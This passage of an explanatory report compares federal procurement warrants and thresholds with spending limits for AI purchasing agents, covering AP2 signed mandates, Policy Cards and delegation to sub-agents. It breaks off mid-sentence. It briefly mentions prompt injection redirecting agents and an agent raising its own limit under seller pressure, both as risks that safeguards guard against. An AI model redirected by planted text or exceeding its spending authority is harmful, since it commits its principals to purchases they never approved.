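# Spending and Commitment Authority for AI Agents, Modeled on Government Procurement Warrants

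## Delegated spending authority and AI agents that buy

Delegated spending authority is the power to spend someone else's money, or to make commitments they will have to pay for, within limits they set. The person, firm or government whose money is at risk is called the principal. A nurse who orders gloves for a hospital has this authority, as does a teenager sent to the shop with a parent's card and a list.

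Governments have elaborate rules on delegated spending authority because they buy in huge quantities through officials whom senior leaders cannot watch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, describes the United States federal government as the world's largest buyer. For more than four decades, that government has kept its main purchasing rules in a single regulation, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR specifies who may sign a contract and what happens when someone makes a deal without the authority to do so.

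An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, some of which cost money. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that they were connecting Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agent system, so that AI agents could eventually complete purchases without the user checking out by hand each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide what needs approval, and the envisioned uses ranged from consumer shopping to business invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing power. Users would have to decide how much an agent may spend, and procurement officials have long set similar limits.

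### An invented firm

Suppose a firm of ten people uses an AI agent to buy what the office needs. The agent may spend up to $200 on a purchase without approval. For purchases above $200 and up to $1,000, it needs the office manager's approval, and above $1,000 it needs the owner's. Its purchases may not total more than $3,000 in a month.

The agent can order $85 of printer toner without asking anyone. A $640 desk chair needs the office manager's approval, and a $1,900 laptop needs the owner's. If all three purchases go through in the same month, the agent has used $2,625 of its $3,000 monthly limit, and a second $640 chair would exceed that limit even if the office manager approved it.

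The limits are a compromise between having the owner approve every purchase, which would save little time, and letting the agent buy without approval, which would leave the owner to learn about purchases from the bank statement. The firm can absorb a mistaken $200 purchase, and probably several, and it would rather accept that risk than have the owner review routine orders such as toner.

### Promising comes before paying

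In business purchases, the promise to pay can come weeks before the payment, whereas at a shop counter the two happen within seconds of each other. Suppose the agent emails a printer on March 3 to order brochures for $180. The printer accepts the same day, delivers on March 20 and sends an invoice, which the firm pays in April. The firm has been bound by the order since March 3. If the owner changes their mind on March 5, refusing to pay in April will not undo the order, because by then the printer has a contract and a claim.

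The act of March 3 is a commitment: a promise to a seller that the principal may have to honor, made before any money moves. (Budget offices also use the word for money they set aside for a pending purchase. "Reservation" is a better name for that, since no seller has a promise yet.)

Some commitments require no payment when they are made but still change what the two sides owe each other. Under the federal rules, a contracting officer's representative, the employee who helps monitor a contractor's work, has no authority to make commitments or changes that affect price, quality, quantity or delivery. The representative therefore may not agree to a later delivery date.

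A commitment can also be much larger than the first payment under it. If the agent signs the firm up for software at $60 a month on a twelve-month term, it commits the firm to $720. A control applied only to individual charges would allow all twelve, since each is under $200. The FAR measures a purchase by its final anticipated value, including all options, which are rights to buy more later on terms already agreed. By that measure, the subscription is a $720 purchase from the start and should go to the office manager.

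Payment controls are still useful. A card that refuses any charge above $200 will stop a mistaken $2,000 order at most online shops, because they require payment before shipping. Such controls are weakest where the seller bills later, as with invoices, subscriptions and free trials that turn into paid plans. Visa's share of the OpenAI arrangement, as Axios describes it, includes fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, all of which act on payments. A chargeback returns the money but does not by itself cancel what the buyer agreed to. The approval requirements would close this gap only if the agent needed approval before accepting a seller's terms, since approval just before payment would come too late to prevent the commitment. In June, Visa and OpenAI did not yet know exactly what the system would look like for users.

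### The federal system in outline

The main control in federal purchasing is over who can commit the government to a contract. Under the rewritten Part 1 of the FAR, published on the government's *FAR Overhaul* pages, only contracting officers, who are appointed in writing, may sign, administer or terminate contracts on behalf of the government. The certificate of appointment, commonly known as a warrant, states the limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law or regulation. The appointing official must also give the officer clear written instructions about what the officer can and cannot do.

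Before signing a contract, the officer must ensure that it meets every legal requirement, including any clearances and approvals, and that funds are available. These checks come first because the signature creates the obligation. If a finance clerk finds the account empty only when the invoice arrives, the government already owes the money.

Contracting offices would be overwhelmed if they had to handle every small purchase. The rewritten Part 1 therefore encourages agency heads to give small purchase authority to the employees, or members of the armed forces, who will use the goods or services themselves. This authority covers purchases up to the micro-purchase threshold, which has been $15,000 for most federal purchases since October 2025. Like a contracting officer's authority, it requires a written appointment, but not the full certificate. A laboratory technician with this authority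 can buy a $400 pump but must go to a contracting officer for a $400,000 microscope.

The older text of *Part 1* (2026), which remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls for a move from "risk avoidance" to "risk management" because trying to eliminate all risk would cost taxpayers too much. Both versions assign decisions, and accountability for them, to the lowest level the law allows. The government accepts that some bad purchases will follow, as the ten-person firm does on a smaller scale.

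Both versions of the FAR also let staff treat a practice as allowed if the FAR does not address it, no other law forbids it, and it serves the government's interests. This permission covers methods of buying and gives nobody more power to sign, though a newcomer could easily misread it. Contracting officers can bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. An officer may therefore try an unfamiliar way of running a competition because no rule forbids it, but an employee whose appointment does not mention signing leases may not sign one.

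The same distinction applies in a firm. An AI agent told to "keep the office stocked" can choose the shop, the brand and the day of the week, but it isn't authorized to sign a two-year supply contract, even if signing early would earn a large discount. A capable new employee would probably understand this without being told, but an AI agent might not, which is a reason to write the limits down separately from the task.

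When a government representative exceeds the limit on their authority, they make an unauthorized commitment, which the FAR defines as an agreement that is not binding solely because the representative lacked authority to make it. The seller therefore bears much of the risk. Private firms cannot count on the same protection, because a court may enforce a deal made without actual authority if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the firm led the seller to reasonably believe the agent was authorized.

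### Which text applies in 2026

Anyone who looks these rules up will find two versions with different section numbers, and a third on its way.

Subpart 1.6 of the codified FAR, the version in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the rules on contracting officers. The government amended the codified text on March 13, 2026. *Publication of FAC 2026-01* (2026), the notice of that amendment, lists a change to trade agreement thresholds but nothing on contracting authority.

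The rewritten text comes from the government's "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul," which began in 2025 under Executive Order 14275. The FAR Council (the government's procurement policy chief and the heads of the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA) has redrafted each part in plainer language and removed most provisions not required by statute or executive order. The redraft of Part 1 moves the rules on contracting authority to subpart 1.4.

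This redraft is model text that applies to an agency only after the agency issues a class deviation, a formal departure from the FAR that covers more than one contract action. According to the Council's questions and answers on the overhaul, also titled *FAR Overhaul*, agencies should adopt each part within 30 days of its release and keep using their deviations until a final rule replaces them. They need the Council's approval to change the wording unless a statute specific to the agency requires the change. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model text, the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). For most purposes, then, the rewritten Part 1 is the text in use, although the codified version is still on the books.

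The third version is the set of proposed rules that would make the rewrite permanent. The Council plans twelve. It published the first four, including the one for Part 1, on June 23, 2026, and took comments for 30 days. Another four followed on September 18, with comments due October 19. Wiley reported in June that people widely expected final rules to take effect in 2026, but its September analysis, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), notes that the new proposals give no date for final rules. On October 1, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) confirmed that Kevin Rhodes, who had spoken for the June proposals as the government's procurement policy chief, was staying on in a limited role to help implement the overhaul. According to these accounts, no final rule had replaced the codified Part 1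 by early October.

The wording could still change. Under the model text of Part 1, every section not required by statute expires after four years unless the Council renews it. The June proposal would instead have the Council review these sections periodically, with public comment, and keep each in effect until a new rulemaking removed it. But the Part 1 revisions that Wiley highlights concern expiry dates and the handling of forms, not who may sign a contract.

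Where the overhaul changes a contracting officer's position, it mostly widens the officer's discretion in how to run a purchase. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* finds that the new text uses "may" and "should" more and "shall" less, and predicts that decisions will vary more between agencies and between individual officers as a result. The dollar limit on an officer's certificate still applies as before.

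### Setting the firm beside the government

The firm's limits resemble the federal ones on a smaller scale. The $200 allowance works like micro-purchase authority, and the office manager and the owner roughly correspond to contracting officers with smaller and larger warrants.

The match is loose in at least one respect that matters for design. When a federal employee needs something above the micro-purchase threshold, the purchase passes to a contracting officer, who signs the contract and is responsible for it. In the firm, the office manager approves the $640 chair, but the AI agent then places the order. The agent could therefore commit the firm to slightly different terms from those the manager saw, such as a different delivery charge or an added extended warranty. The firm could copy the government more closely by having the office manager place the order, but it would lose some of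 the convenience it bought the agent for.

Federal rules also provide little guidance on software as a buyer. The passage on micro-purchase authority refers to individuals who are employees or service members, which leaves no obvious place for an AI agent. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in late October that no federal acquisition rule covers even the more limited use of AI to help assess bids.

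Comparing contracting officers with AI agents that buy requires two sets of sources. Regulations, audits and court decisions cover officials who sign contracts, while product announcements, payment specifications and AI research cover software that pays. The two fields also use different terms. In payments, the closest equivalent to a contracting officer's warrant is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an AI agent to buy or pay.

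## The written grant of authority

### From appointment to certificate

The head of a federal agency, or someone the head designates, appoints the agency's contracting officers. Some agencies divide the job further. Under the Labor Department's rule, *2901.602-1 Authority*, the head of a buying office must submit a written request for any warrant above the micro-purchase threshold, and the department's senior procurement executive signs the warrant.

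Issuing a warrant and signing a contract are separate powers. The Federal Highway Administration lets some of its field directors issue warrants for smaller purchases, but those directors may not sign contracts unless they are also appointed as contracting officers.

The certificate is Standard Form 1402. Under *1.603-3 Appointment*, a section of the codified FAR, it can omit limits already in law or regulation, such as the FAR's requirement that the officer confirm funds are available. It usually includes a dollar limit that depends on the officer's training, and sometimes separate limits for supplies and construction. The appointing official keeps a copy of every current appointment.

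### What a seller can find out

A seller can ask to see an officer's certificate to check whether the officer may sign. The codified rule on contracting officers, *1.602-1 Authority*, requires agencies to make information about officers' limits "readily available to the public and agency personnel." The Labor Department has its officers display the original warrant in their workspace, which doesn't help a seller who deals with the officer by email.

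Officers have not always followed the rule. Joseph Petrillo, a procurement lawyer, wrote in Route Fifty's *Contracting officers need a public profile* (2006) that some officers produced the certificate on request and others balked. After Hurricane Katrina, contractors hesitated to ship emergency supplies because they could not tell whether the official placing the order had the authority. Petrillo proposed that agencies list their officers on their websites, along with any limits on each officer's authority.

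Nearly all agencies now use the rewritten Part 1 on the *FAR Overhaul* pages. It leaves out the sentence on public availability but still requires the certificate, the written instructions to the officer and the file of copies, all of which stay inside the agency.

A seller also needs the exact wording of the limits, as *Harbert/Lummus v. United States* shows. A contractor on an ethanol plant project backed by the Energy Department had complained of late payments and wanted to know whether the department would fund the project to completion. At a meeting, the deputy director of the program office promised that it would, and the contracting officer, who was present, did not object. The trial court treated that silence as agreement, which would have bound the government.

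In April 1998 the appeals court reversed. It relied on what Route Fifty calls "one garbled sentence" in the officer's warrant, which seemed to require the officer to approve an action in writing before taking it. Nobody had put the promise in writing. Anyone who asked only for the officer's dollar limit would not have learned of the writing requirement. When the contractor asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice defended the reversal in its brief, *Harbert/Lummus Agrifuels Projects v. United States*, arguing that no lawful contract existed.

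### The representative who cannot change the deal

Once work is under way, a contractor may deal mostly with the contracting officer's representative. The officer's written designation must state the extent of the representative's authority and the period it covers. It must also state that the representative cannot delegate this authority and may be personally liable for unauthorized acts.

Representatives may not change the terms of a contract or direct the contractor to work in conflict with them. Their title can mislead people about how much power they have. In *Is the government bound by acts of unauthorized officials?*, Richard Lieberman warns contractors that representatives and contract specialists sound as if they have authority but cannot sign a contract.

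The rewritten FAR requires the contracting officer to send the contractor a copy of the representative's designation. Contractors therefore automatically receive the limits on the authority of the representative, who cannot bind the government, but may have to ask for the limits on the authority of the contracting officer, who can. This makes some sense because contractors are more likely to overestimate the representative's authority.

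The ten-person firm could give an AI agent a similar job. The agent could track deliveries, compare invoices with orders and chase late suppliers, with no power to buy. But an agent with access to email can change a deal with a polite reply. If a supplier writes that the chairs will come two weeks late and the agent replies "that's fine," it may have accepted a new delivery date without spending anything. The firm could have the agent draft such replies for a person to send. The warning about personal liability has no counterpart for the agent because it has nothing to lose.

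### Google's signed mandates

The most detailed public format for granting purchasing authority to an AI agent is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, are taking over its standardization. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

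Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may choose a purchase, while a closed mandate specifies the items, seller and price of a single purchase.

Suppose the agent finds the $640 desk chair while the office manager is available. It assembles the order, and the merchant signs the details. The manager sees the order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The manager approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface produces signed closed mandates for that chair at that price.

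Nobody is watching when the agent places the $85 toner order, so the owner has approved open mandates in advance. When the agent finds a suitable cartridge, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

Each open mandate contains a public cryptographic key. The agent holds the matching private key, and only that private key can produce a valid signature on a closed mandate, so someone who copies the open mandate cannot use it. The public key serves roughly the same purpose as the officer's name on a warrant, but it identifies whatever software can use the private key rather than a particular person. If the agent's provider, the company that supplies and runs it, replaced the underlying AI model, the agent could still sign with the same key.

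AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the checking among several parties:

- The merchant checks that the closed checkout mandate matches the order it signed and meets every limit in the open checkout mandate.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the firm's card, checks the payment mandate before it releases anything the merchant can charge. The card network may check it too.
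- The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment credential belongs to this particular order.

All of these checks must run in deterministic code, which gives the same output for the same input, even if the merchant or the wallet uses its own AI agent. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message redirects an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and tries to limit the damage it can do.

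### The firm's grant, field by field

The table sets the firm's rules beside a federal warrant and an open mandate for January. The shops and the card are invented.

| The firm's rule | On a federal warrant | In the open mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The owner grants the authority | Appointing official's signature | Signature made after the owner approves |
| The AI agent holds it | Officer's name | The agent's public key |
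| Up to $200 per purchase | Dollar limit | Amount range, maximum 20000 (cents) |
| Up to $3,000 a month | No standard entry; the officer confirms funds before signing | Budget, maximum 3000.00 |
| Three approved shops | No standard entry; the officer chooses sellers under the FAR | Allowed merchants and allowed payees |
| What the office needs | Kinds of purchase, such as supplies | Line items, by product identifier and quantity |
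| January only | In force until terminated, unless the certificate sets an end | Payment dates from January 1 to 31, and an expiry time |
| The firm's card | No counterpart | Allowed payment instrument |
| Manager approves from $200 to $1,000, owner above that | Purchase passes to an officer with a larger warrant | No field |

Several rows are looser matches than they appear. The budget is a total for the life of the mandate and never resets, so the owner would have to approve a new mandate each month. AP2 has a "monthly" setting for repeated use, but it makes the agent wait a month between purchases. The firm would need the "on demand" setting and someone to keep the running total.

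It's also unclear how well the specification supports a standing grant of this kind. It allows repeated use of a payment mandate, but it forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. That rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several orders under one mandate, but the firm wants its agent to do that for office supplies. Before relying on a monthly mandate, the firm would need to know how its wallet reconciles the two rules.

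Line items require the order to contain exactly the listed products in the listed quantities, so a merchant could not add an extended warranty. But the owner can't list in January every product the office will need. The firm could leave the line items out, but then the agent could buy anything the three shops sell for $200 or less.

Even the $200 limit could be misread, because the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it writes a sample budget as 1000.00, apparently in dollars. Software that read the firm's limit of 20000 cents as dollars would allow a $20,000 purchase.

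### What the fields cannot hold

The firm can partly close the gap in the table's last row. A $640 chair exceeds the open mandate's amount limit, and the agent can then ask a person to approve closed mandates for it. However, AP2 refers to that person only as the user. It has no constraint that would require the owner's approval for a $1,900 laptop but accept the office manager's for the chair, so the firm would have to route each request to the right person itself.

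Suppose the owner also tells the agent to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. Many people would give an assistant this instruction, but the mandate has no way to express it. The sample order in the documentation includes a return policy, "30-day returns," but none of the constraints checks it. The agent could buy a $180 nonrefundable conference ticket from an approved seller, and the purchase would pass every check.

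AP2 lets developers define new constraints, including one for refunds. But a merchant or wallet that doesn't recognize a constraint must treat it as failed, and can then send the agent back for the user's direct approval. This is the safe way to handle an unknown rule, but until sellers widely adopted the new constraint, the agent would ask the owner about refundable toner too.

The amount range also has the same weakness as a card limit for subscriptions. It applies only to the payment in the mandate, so it would allow the first $60 charge for the year of software.

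Rules such as "ask first" fit more easily into a format that the firm enforces on its own side. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies a deployed agent. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and an effect, which must be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. The owner's refund rule could become "if the item is nonrefundable, require escalation." A second rule could require escalation for any order above $200.

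Mavračić's example rules for a bank's payment agent show the appeal of this format and how easily a rule-writer can leave a gap. The agent may pay up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is low and the customer has paid that recipient before. It must escalate a payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient, and refuse any payment to a recipient under sanctions. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient matches none of the three printed rules, because it is too small to require escalation and the recipient is too new for automatic approval. The printed rules are only a selection, so another may cover this case. If none does, the outcome depends on a default that someone has to choose.

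A Policy Card also depends on reliable facts. If the agent decides whether a ticket is refundable, the rule fails when the agent misreads the seller's terms. A yes-or-no refund entry in the order, signed by the merchant, would be more reliable. Unlike a mandate, the card also gives the seller nothing to check. The firm could use both, with the card determining when the agent must ask for approval and the mandate proving to outsiders what a person approved.

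### Passing authority on

The rewritten FAR allows every authority to be delegated unless it specifically provides otherwise. The representative's designation is one exception. Another is the power to approve an unauthorized commitment after the fact, which an agency may not delegate below the chief of the contracting office.

A contracting officer cannot delegate a warrant to a colleague, even temporarily, so the colleague needs a separate appointment from someone with the power to appoint contracting officers.

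AI agents raise the same issue when one of them hands part of a task to another, often called a sub-agent. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that authority may only narrow at each handoff. A grant has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, infrastructure outside the AI model combines the first agent's grant with the permissions set for the second agent's role:

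S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its own grant and the delegating agent's, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. Suppose the firm's agent may buy from a stationer, a print shop and an electronics shop. It delegates the purchase of brochures to a sub-agent whose role allows it to buy from the print shop and a photo library. The sub-agent may use only the print shop, because the first agent had no authority to buy from the photo library and so could not pass any on.

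Muruaga tested an implementation on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and every one produced the expected result. The tests are evidence that the software follows the rule, but not that the rule suits purchasing. The model's budget ceilings may only fall along the chain, but they limit things like the number of handoffs and computing cost, not dollars spent with sellers. Two sub-agents could also plan to spend the same remaining money, even if each had a lower ceiling than the agent above it.

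In federal practice, a Highway Administration director with no power to sign contracts can issue a warrant that gives someone else that power, because the power to appoint is separate from the power to buy. Under Muruaga's rule, by contrast, an agent that coordinates others must itself hold every permission they will need, even if it never buys anything, which makes it an attractive target for an attacker.

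The firm could avoid this by having the owner approve a separate mandate for each sub-agent's key, much as each contracting officer receives a certificate. The owner would then have more approvals to make. The firm would have little choice under the current AP2 specification, which does not cover the delegation of mandates from one agent to another.

### Is a signed mandate a warrant?

A signed mandate works well as a certificate. It improves on the federal certificate in one respect, because the merchant and the payment companies must check it at every purchase, while a government contractor may have to press an officer to see the form. The firm can also keep its limits fairly private, since the payment mandate goes to the wallet and the payment companies, and the merchant need not learn that the firm would have paid up to $200.

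These advantages depend on the seller asking for a mandate. The agent ordered the brochures by email rather than through a checkout, so no step in the sale prompted anyone to verify a mandate.

The comparison is weakest at the step before the signature. A senior official decides what a contracting officer may do and signs the certificate. In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandate that will limit it. The specification leaves the details of this process out of scope.

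Suppose the owner tells the agent, "Get us two desk lamps, nothing we can't send back, and don't go mad on price." The agent drafts a mandate for two lamps of a certain model, from an approved shop, for no more than $200. The owner never gave that limit, which is the agent's reading of "don't go mad on price." The agent has also left out the condition about returns because the mandate has no field for it. The owner glances at the screen, recognizes the lamps and signs. The signature proves that the owner approved those fields, but not that they match the request. If the lamps turn out to be nonreturnable, the signed record will support the shop's side in a dispute.

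AP2 has safeguards against mistranslation. The agent must repeat back its interpretation of the request, the user approves on a screen that the agent does not control, and a merchant unsure whether it can meet the request may bring the user back to confirm. But people are more likely to notice a wrong entry on a screen than a missing one, so the firm could save the original instruction with the mandate and have the approval screen list any part of the instruction that the mandate doesn't enforce.

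AP2 also lets the agent's provider, rather than the owner, sign the mandate with its own key once the owner has approved it. This is like a staffing agency signing the warrants of the temporary workers it supplies. The merchant then relies on the provider's word that the owner agreed.

Human drafting can also be unclear. It took two courts to settle the meaning of one sentence in the *Harbert/Lummus* warrant. Software will apply a mandate's amount limit the same way every time. But a contracting officer's certificate can be brief because a large body of law and regulation applies even when the certificate doesn't mention it. If a mandate omits the list of payees, the agent can pay anyone the remaining limits allow, so the firm has to write its own standing rules or accept whatever the mandate leaves open.

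## Dollar tiers and how a holder qualifies for them

Two sets of rules shape the dollar limit on a warrant. The FAR has two government-wide thresholds that determine how much procedure a purchase needs. Each agency then decides what dollar limits its warrants will carry and what an official must do to qualify for one.

### The two federal thresholds

The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) contains the rule that raised both thresholds on October 1, 2025. The micro-purchase threshold went from $10,000 to $15,000, and the simplified acquisition threshold went from $250,000 to $350,000. Some purchases have different limits:

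| Kind of purchase | Micro-purchase threshold | Simplified acquisition threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Most purchases | $15,000 | $350,000 |
| Construction under the federal wage law | $2,000 | $350,000 |
| Services under the federal service-labor law | $2,500 | $350,000 |
| Military contingencies, major disasters and certain attacks, inside the US | $25,000 | $1 million |
| The same emergencies, outside the US | $40,000 | $2 million |
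| Humanitarian or peacekeeping operations outside the US | $15,000 | $650,000 |
| Purchases from universities and nonprofit research bodies | $15,000, or more if the agency head approves | $350,000 |

Above the micro-purchase threshold, purchases pass from ordinary staff to contracting officers. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, describes how the officer's work changes at the simplified acquisition threshold. Below it, the officer can ask sellers for informal quotations and use their own judgment. Above it, the officer usually has to write a plan for how a team will score the proposals, and then negotiate with the highest-rated bidders. A disappointed bidder can formally protest the decision.

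The higher threshold matters less for things the general public also buys. Officers may use simplified procedures for certain commercial products and services up to $9 million, so a $400,000 order of office computers may need less paperwork than a $400,000 custom-built sensor.

Most federal purchases are small. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the government's contract database recorded an average of about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less and about 235,000 between $10,000 and $250,000. On those figures, the 2025 threshold increases would move roughly 49,000 awards a year into the lightest tier and 5,000 into the middle one.

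The thresholds rose because a statute requires the FAR Council to adjust them for inflation every five years, not because anyone judged federal buyers to be more reliable. Many commenters asked for thresholds of $25,000 and $500,000, the figures in a bill before Congress, but the Council replied that their request was outside the scope of the rule.

The statute also excludes some thresholds from inflation adjustment. According to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* (the micro-purchase and simplified acquisition thresholds), the general micro-purchase limit has risen from $2,500 in 1994 to $15,000. The limit for construction has been $2,000 since at least 2002, so it covers less work every year as prices rise. A firm that sets a $200 limit for its AI agent and never updates it will have the same problem, though it will notice other problems with the agent sooner.

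The emergency limits apply only if the head of the agency determines that the purchase supports the emergency. This rule is worth copying for AI agents. If a pipe bursts at the ten-person firm on a Saturday, it seems reasonable for the owner to raise the agent's limit to $1,000 for the weekend, as long as the owner, not the agent, declares the emergency. If the agent could raise its own limit whenever a purchase looked urgent, any seller could get past the limit by claiming the offer ends in ten minutes.

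### The Air Force ladder

Agencies design their own warrant ladders. The Air Force's *MP5301.603-90 Selection, Appointment, and Termination of Appointment of Contracting Officers* allows warrants at only five values:

| Warrant | Contracting experience | Professional certification | Written test | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-dollar | 1 year | No | No | None |
| Simplified acquisition threshold | 1 year | No | No | None |
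| $5 million | 2 years | Yes | Yes | None |
| $25 million | 2 years | Yes | Yes | Vetting process that the appointing official establishes |
| Unlimited | 2 years | Yes | Yes | Bachelor's degree and a warrant board |

A supervisor or someone more senior must also nominate each candidate. The zero-dollar warrant covers administrative actions that involve no money, yet it requires as much experience as a $350,000 warrant. That makes sense if a contract change can cause problems even when no money is involved.

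The written test lasts two hours and has 25 randomly selected questions on federal, defense and Air Force purchasing rules. It is open book, but candidates may not bring notes or put tabs in their copies of the regulations. Each question is worth two points, one for the right answer and one for citing the exact paragraph that supports it. A candidate who cites the right paragraph but gives the wrong answer gets no points, because the Air Force treats this as a failure to understand the rule.

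The pass mark is 80%, or 40 of the 50 points. Someone who answered every question correctly from memory but cited no paragraphs would score 25 and fail. The test mainly rewards looking things up and reading them carefully. Arguably, a contracting officer should do the same before signing something unfamiliar. Anyone who fails twice must wait three months to try again.

Only candidates for unlimited warrants (those above $25 million) appear before a board. The board has at least five members, who may include contracting supervisors, a lawyer and a small business specialist. The candidate must answer or discuss at least ten questions, seven of them from a restricted bank of scenarios. The board considers communication skills and "overall demeanor" as well as knowledge. The appointing official can then grant the unlimited warrant, a smaller one or none.

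The minimum experience requirement stops rising at $5 million. Above that, the Air Force relies on senior people examining each candidate. Limiting a warrant's scope can also partly substitute for testing, so a candidate can get a $5 million warrant without the written test if it covers only administrative changes or the release of funds in stages.

### What counts toward the limit

A dollar limit needs a rule about what to count. The FAR applies its thresholds to the final anticipated value, including options. The rewritten text on the *FAR Overhaul* pages adds that if a contract sets a maximum quantity or a ceiling price, or if the price depends on future events, the officer must count the most that the government could end up paying.

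Air Force warrant limits instead apply to "the instant contract action," which is the one the officer is about to sign. If a contract costs $4 million for its first year and has four one-year options at the same price, the FAR treats it as a $20 million purchase from the start. On a plain reading of the Air Force rule, an officer with a $5 million warrant can sign for the first year and for each extension when it comes up.

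Both measures are useful because the government usually holds one competition for the whole deal but signs each extension separately. The procedure should therefore suit the whole $20 million. The warrant limit determines who signs, and the separate signatures give an officer four later chances to end the deal.

Suppose the firm's AI agent finds a scheduling app for $30 a month that renews automatically until someone cancels it. If the firm counts only the instant action, this is a $30 purchase and the agent can sign up on its own. If the firm counts the final anticipated value, someone has to estimate how long the firm will keep the app. An estimate of one year brings the total to $360, which needs the office manager's approval, while an estimate of three years brings it to $1,080, which needs the owner's.

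The Air Force measure is a poor fit because the subscription renews without further signatures, whereas an officer must act to extend a federal option. Unless someone cancels, the firm's total spending on the app passes $200 in the seventh month and $1,000 in the thirty-fourth.

The FAR measure also works poorly for open-ended subscriptions. They have no maximum price, so the agent could keep any subscription's estimated total under $200 by predicting that the firm will cancel soon. The firm could instead count every open-ended subscription as twelve months and have the agent cancel it after twelve months unless someone approves another year. The scheduling app would then go to the office manager once a year as a $360 purchase.

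### How much discretion to give

Governments can set their thresholds too low as well as too high, and economists have tested the effects of giving buyers more freedom.

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat ran a field experiment with about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday supplies for government offices. Government auditors had to approve the officers' payments in advance. The researchers gave a random group of officers more autonomy, including petty cash they could spend without advance approval and a fixed list of the documents an auditor could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good purchasing, a third got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the rest got neither.

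Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect except where the auditor approved purchases promptly. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that monitoring purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places, and suggests combining more autonomy with rigorous audits afterward.

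Carril studies stand-alone US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, using the increase in the simplified acquisition threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011. Contracts clustered just below $100,000 before the increase and just below $150,000 after it. This suggests that the heavier procedures above the threshold mattered to officers or sellers, since contract values should otherwise have run fairly smoothly past it. Carril finds little sign that officers produced the clustering by splitting purchases.

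Federal budgets also changed over this period, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead. Carril therefore used changes in the number of contracts far from either threshold to estimate how many there would have been near them without the increase. By this estimate, the higher threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, or 7.5% of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. Annual spending rose by $546 million.

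Carril finds that contracts under the heavier rules performed worse after signing, on measures that include delays, cost overruns and terminations. This is some evidence that the additional contracts were not simply waste. The measures reflect how smoothly a contract ran rather than the quality of what the government bought, but they correlated with the service quality ratings that agencies recorded for a sample of information technology contracts.

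Carril then built a model with two types of officer. Aligned officers seek the best deal for the government, while misaligned officers overpay, whether from corruption or plain inefficiency. Heavy rules stop the overpayment but impose costs on everyone. Carril estimates that:

- complying with the heavier rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract, which is about an eighth of the value of a contract just over the old $100,000 threshold
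- aligned officers lead more than 82% of transactions
- the best threshold would be $345,000

The last figure would probably be higher today, because Carril estimated the model on contracts from before the 2011 increase and prices have risen a lot since then. It therefore isn't direct support for today's $350,000. The estimate also counts the value of purchases to the agencies, which may differ from their value to the public.

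Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, combined Italian auction data with a confidential database of firms and officials under investigation for corruption, and found that a large increase in discretionary procedures during the 2000s produced only a minimal increase in auctions won by investigated firms. In Hungary, by contrast, outcomes were worse where officials had more discretion, according to a study by Szucs that Carril cites. Carril's model could reconcile these results, since discretion should help where most officials are aligned and hurt where many are not.

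It is uncertain how much of this applies to an AI agent. One argument for discretion is that people put more effort into decisions they control, and there is little reason to expect this of software. An AI agent also has no relatives whose businesses it could favor, although its provider might have commercial arrangements with some sellers. The structure of Carril's model carries over best. Every check costs something but saves money only when the purchase would otherwise have gone wrong, so small purchases by a fairly reliable buyer may not be worth checking.

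### An approval threshold for the firm

The firm can turn this into a rough calculation. Suppose its AI agent proposes a purchase at price x, and let:

- c be the cost of reviewing the purchase, mostly the reviewer's time
- p be the probability that the purchase is a mistake
- d be the share of mistakes that the reviewer would catch
- u be the share of the price that the firm could not recover after a mistake

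Without a review, the expected loss is p·u·x. A review prevents a share d of that loss, so on average it saves p·d·u·x. It is worth doing when the saving exceeds the cost:

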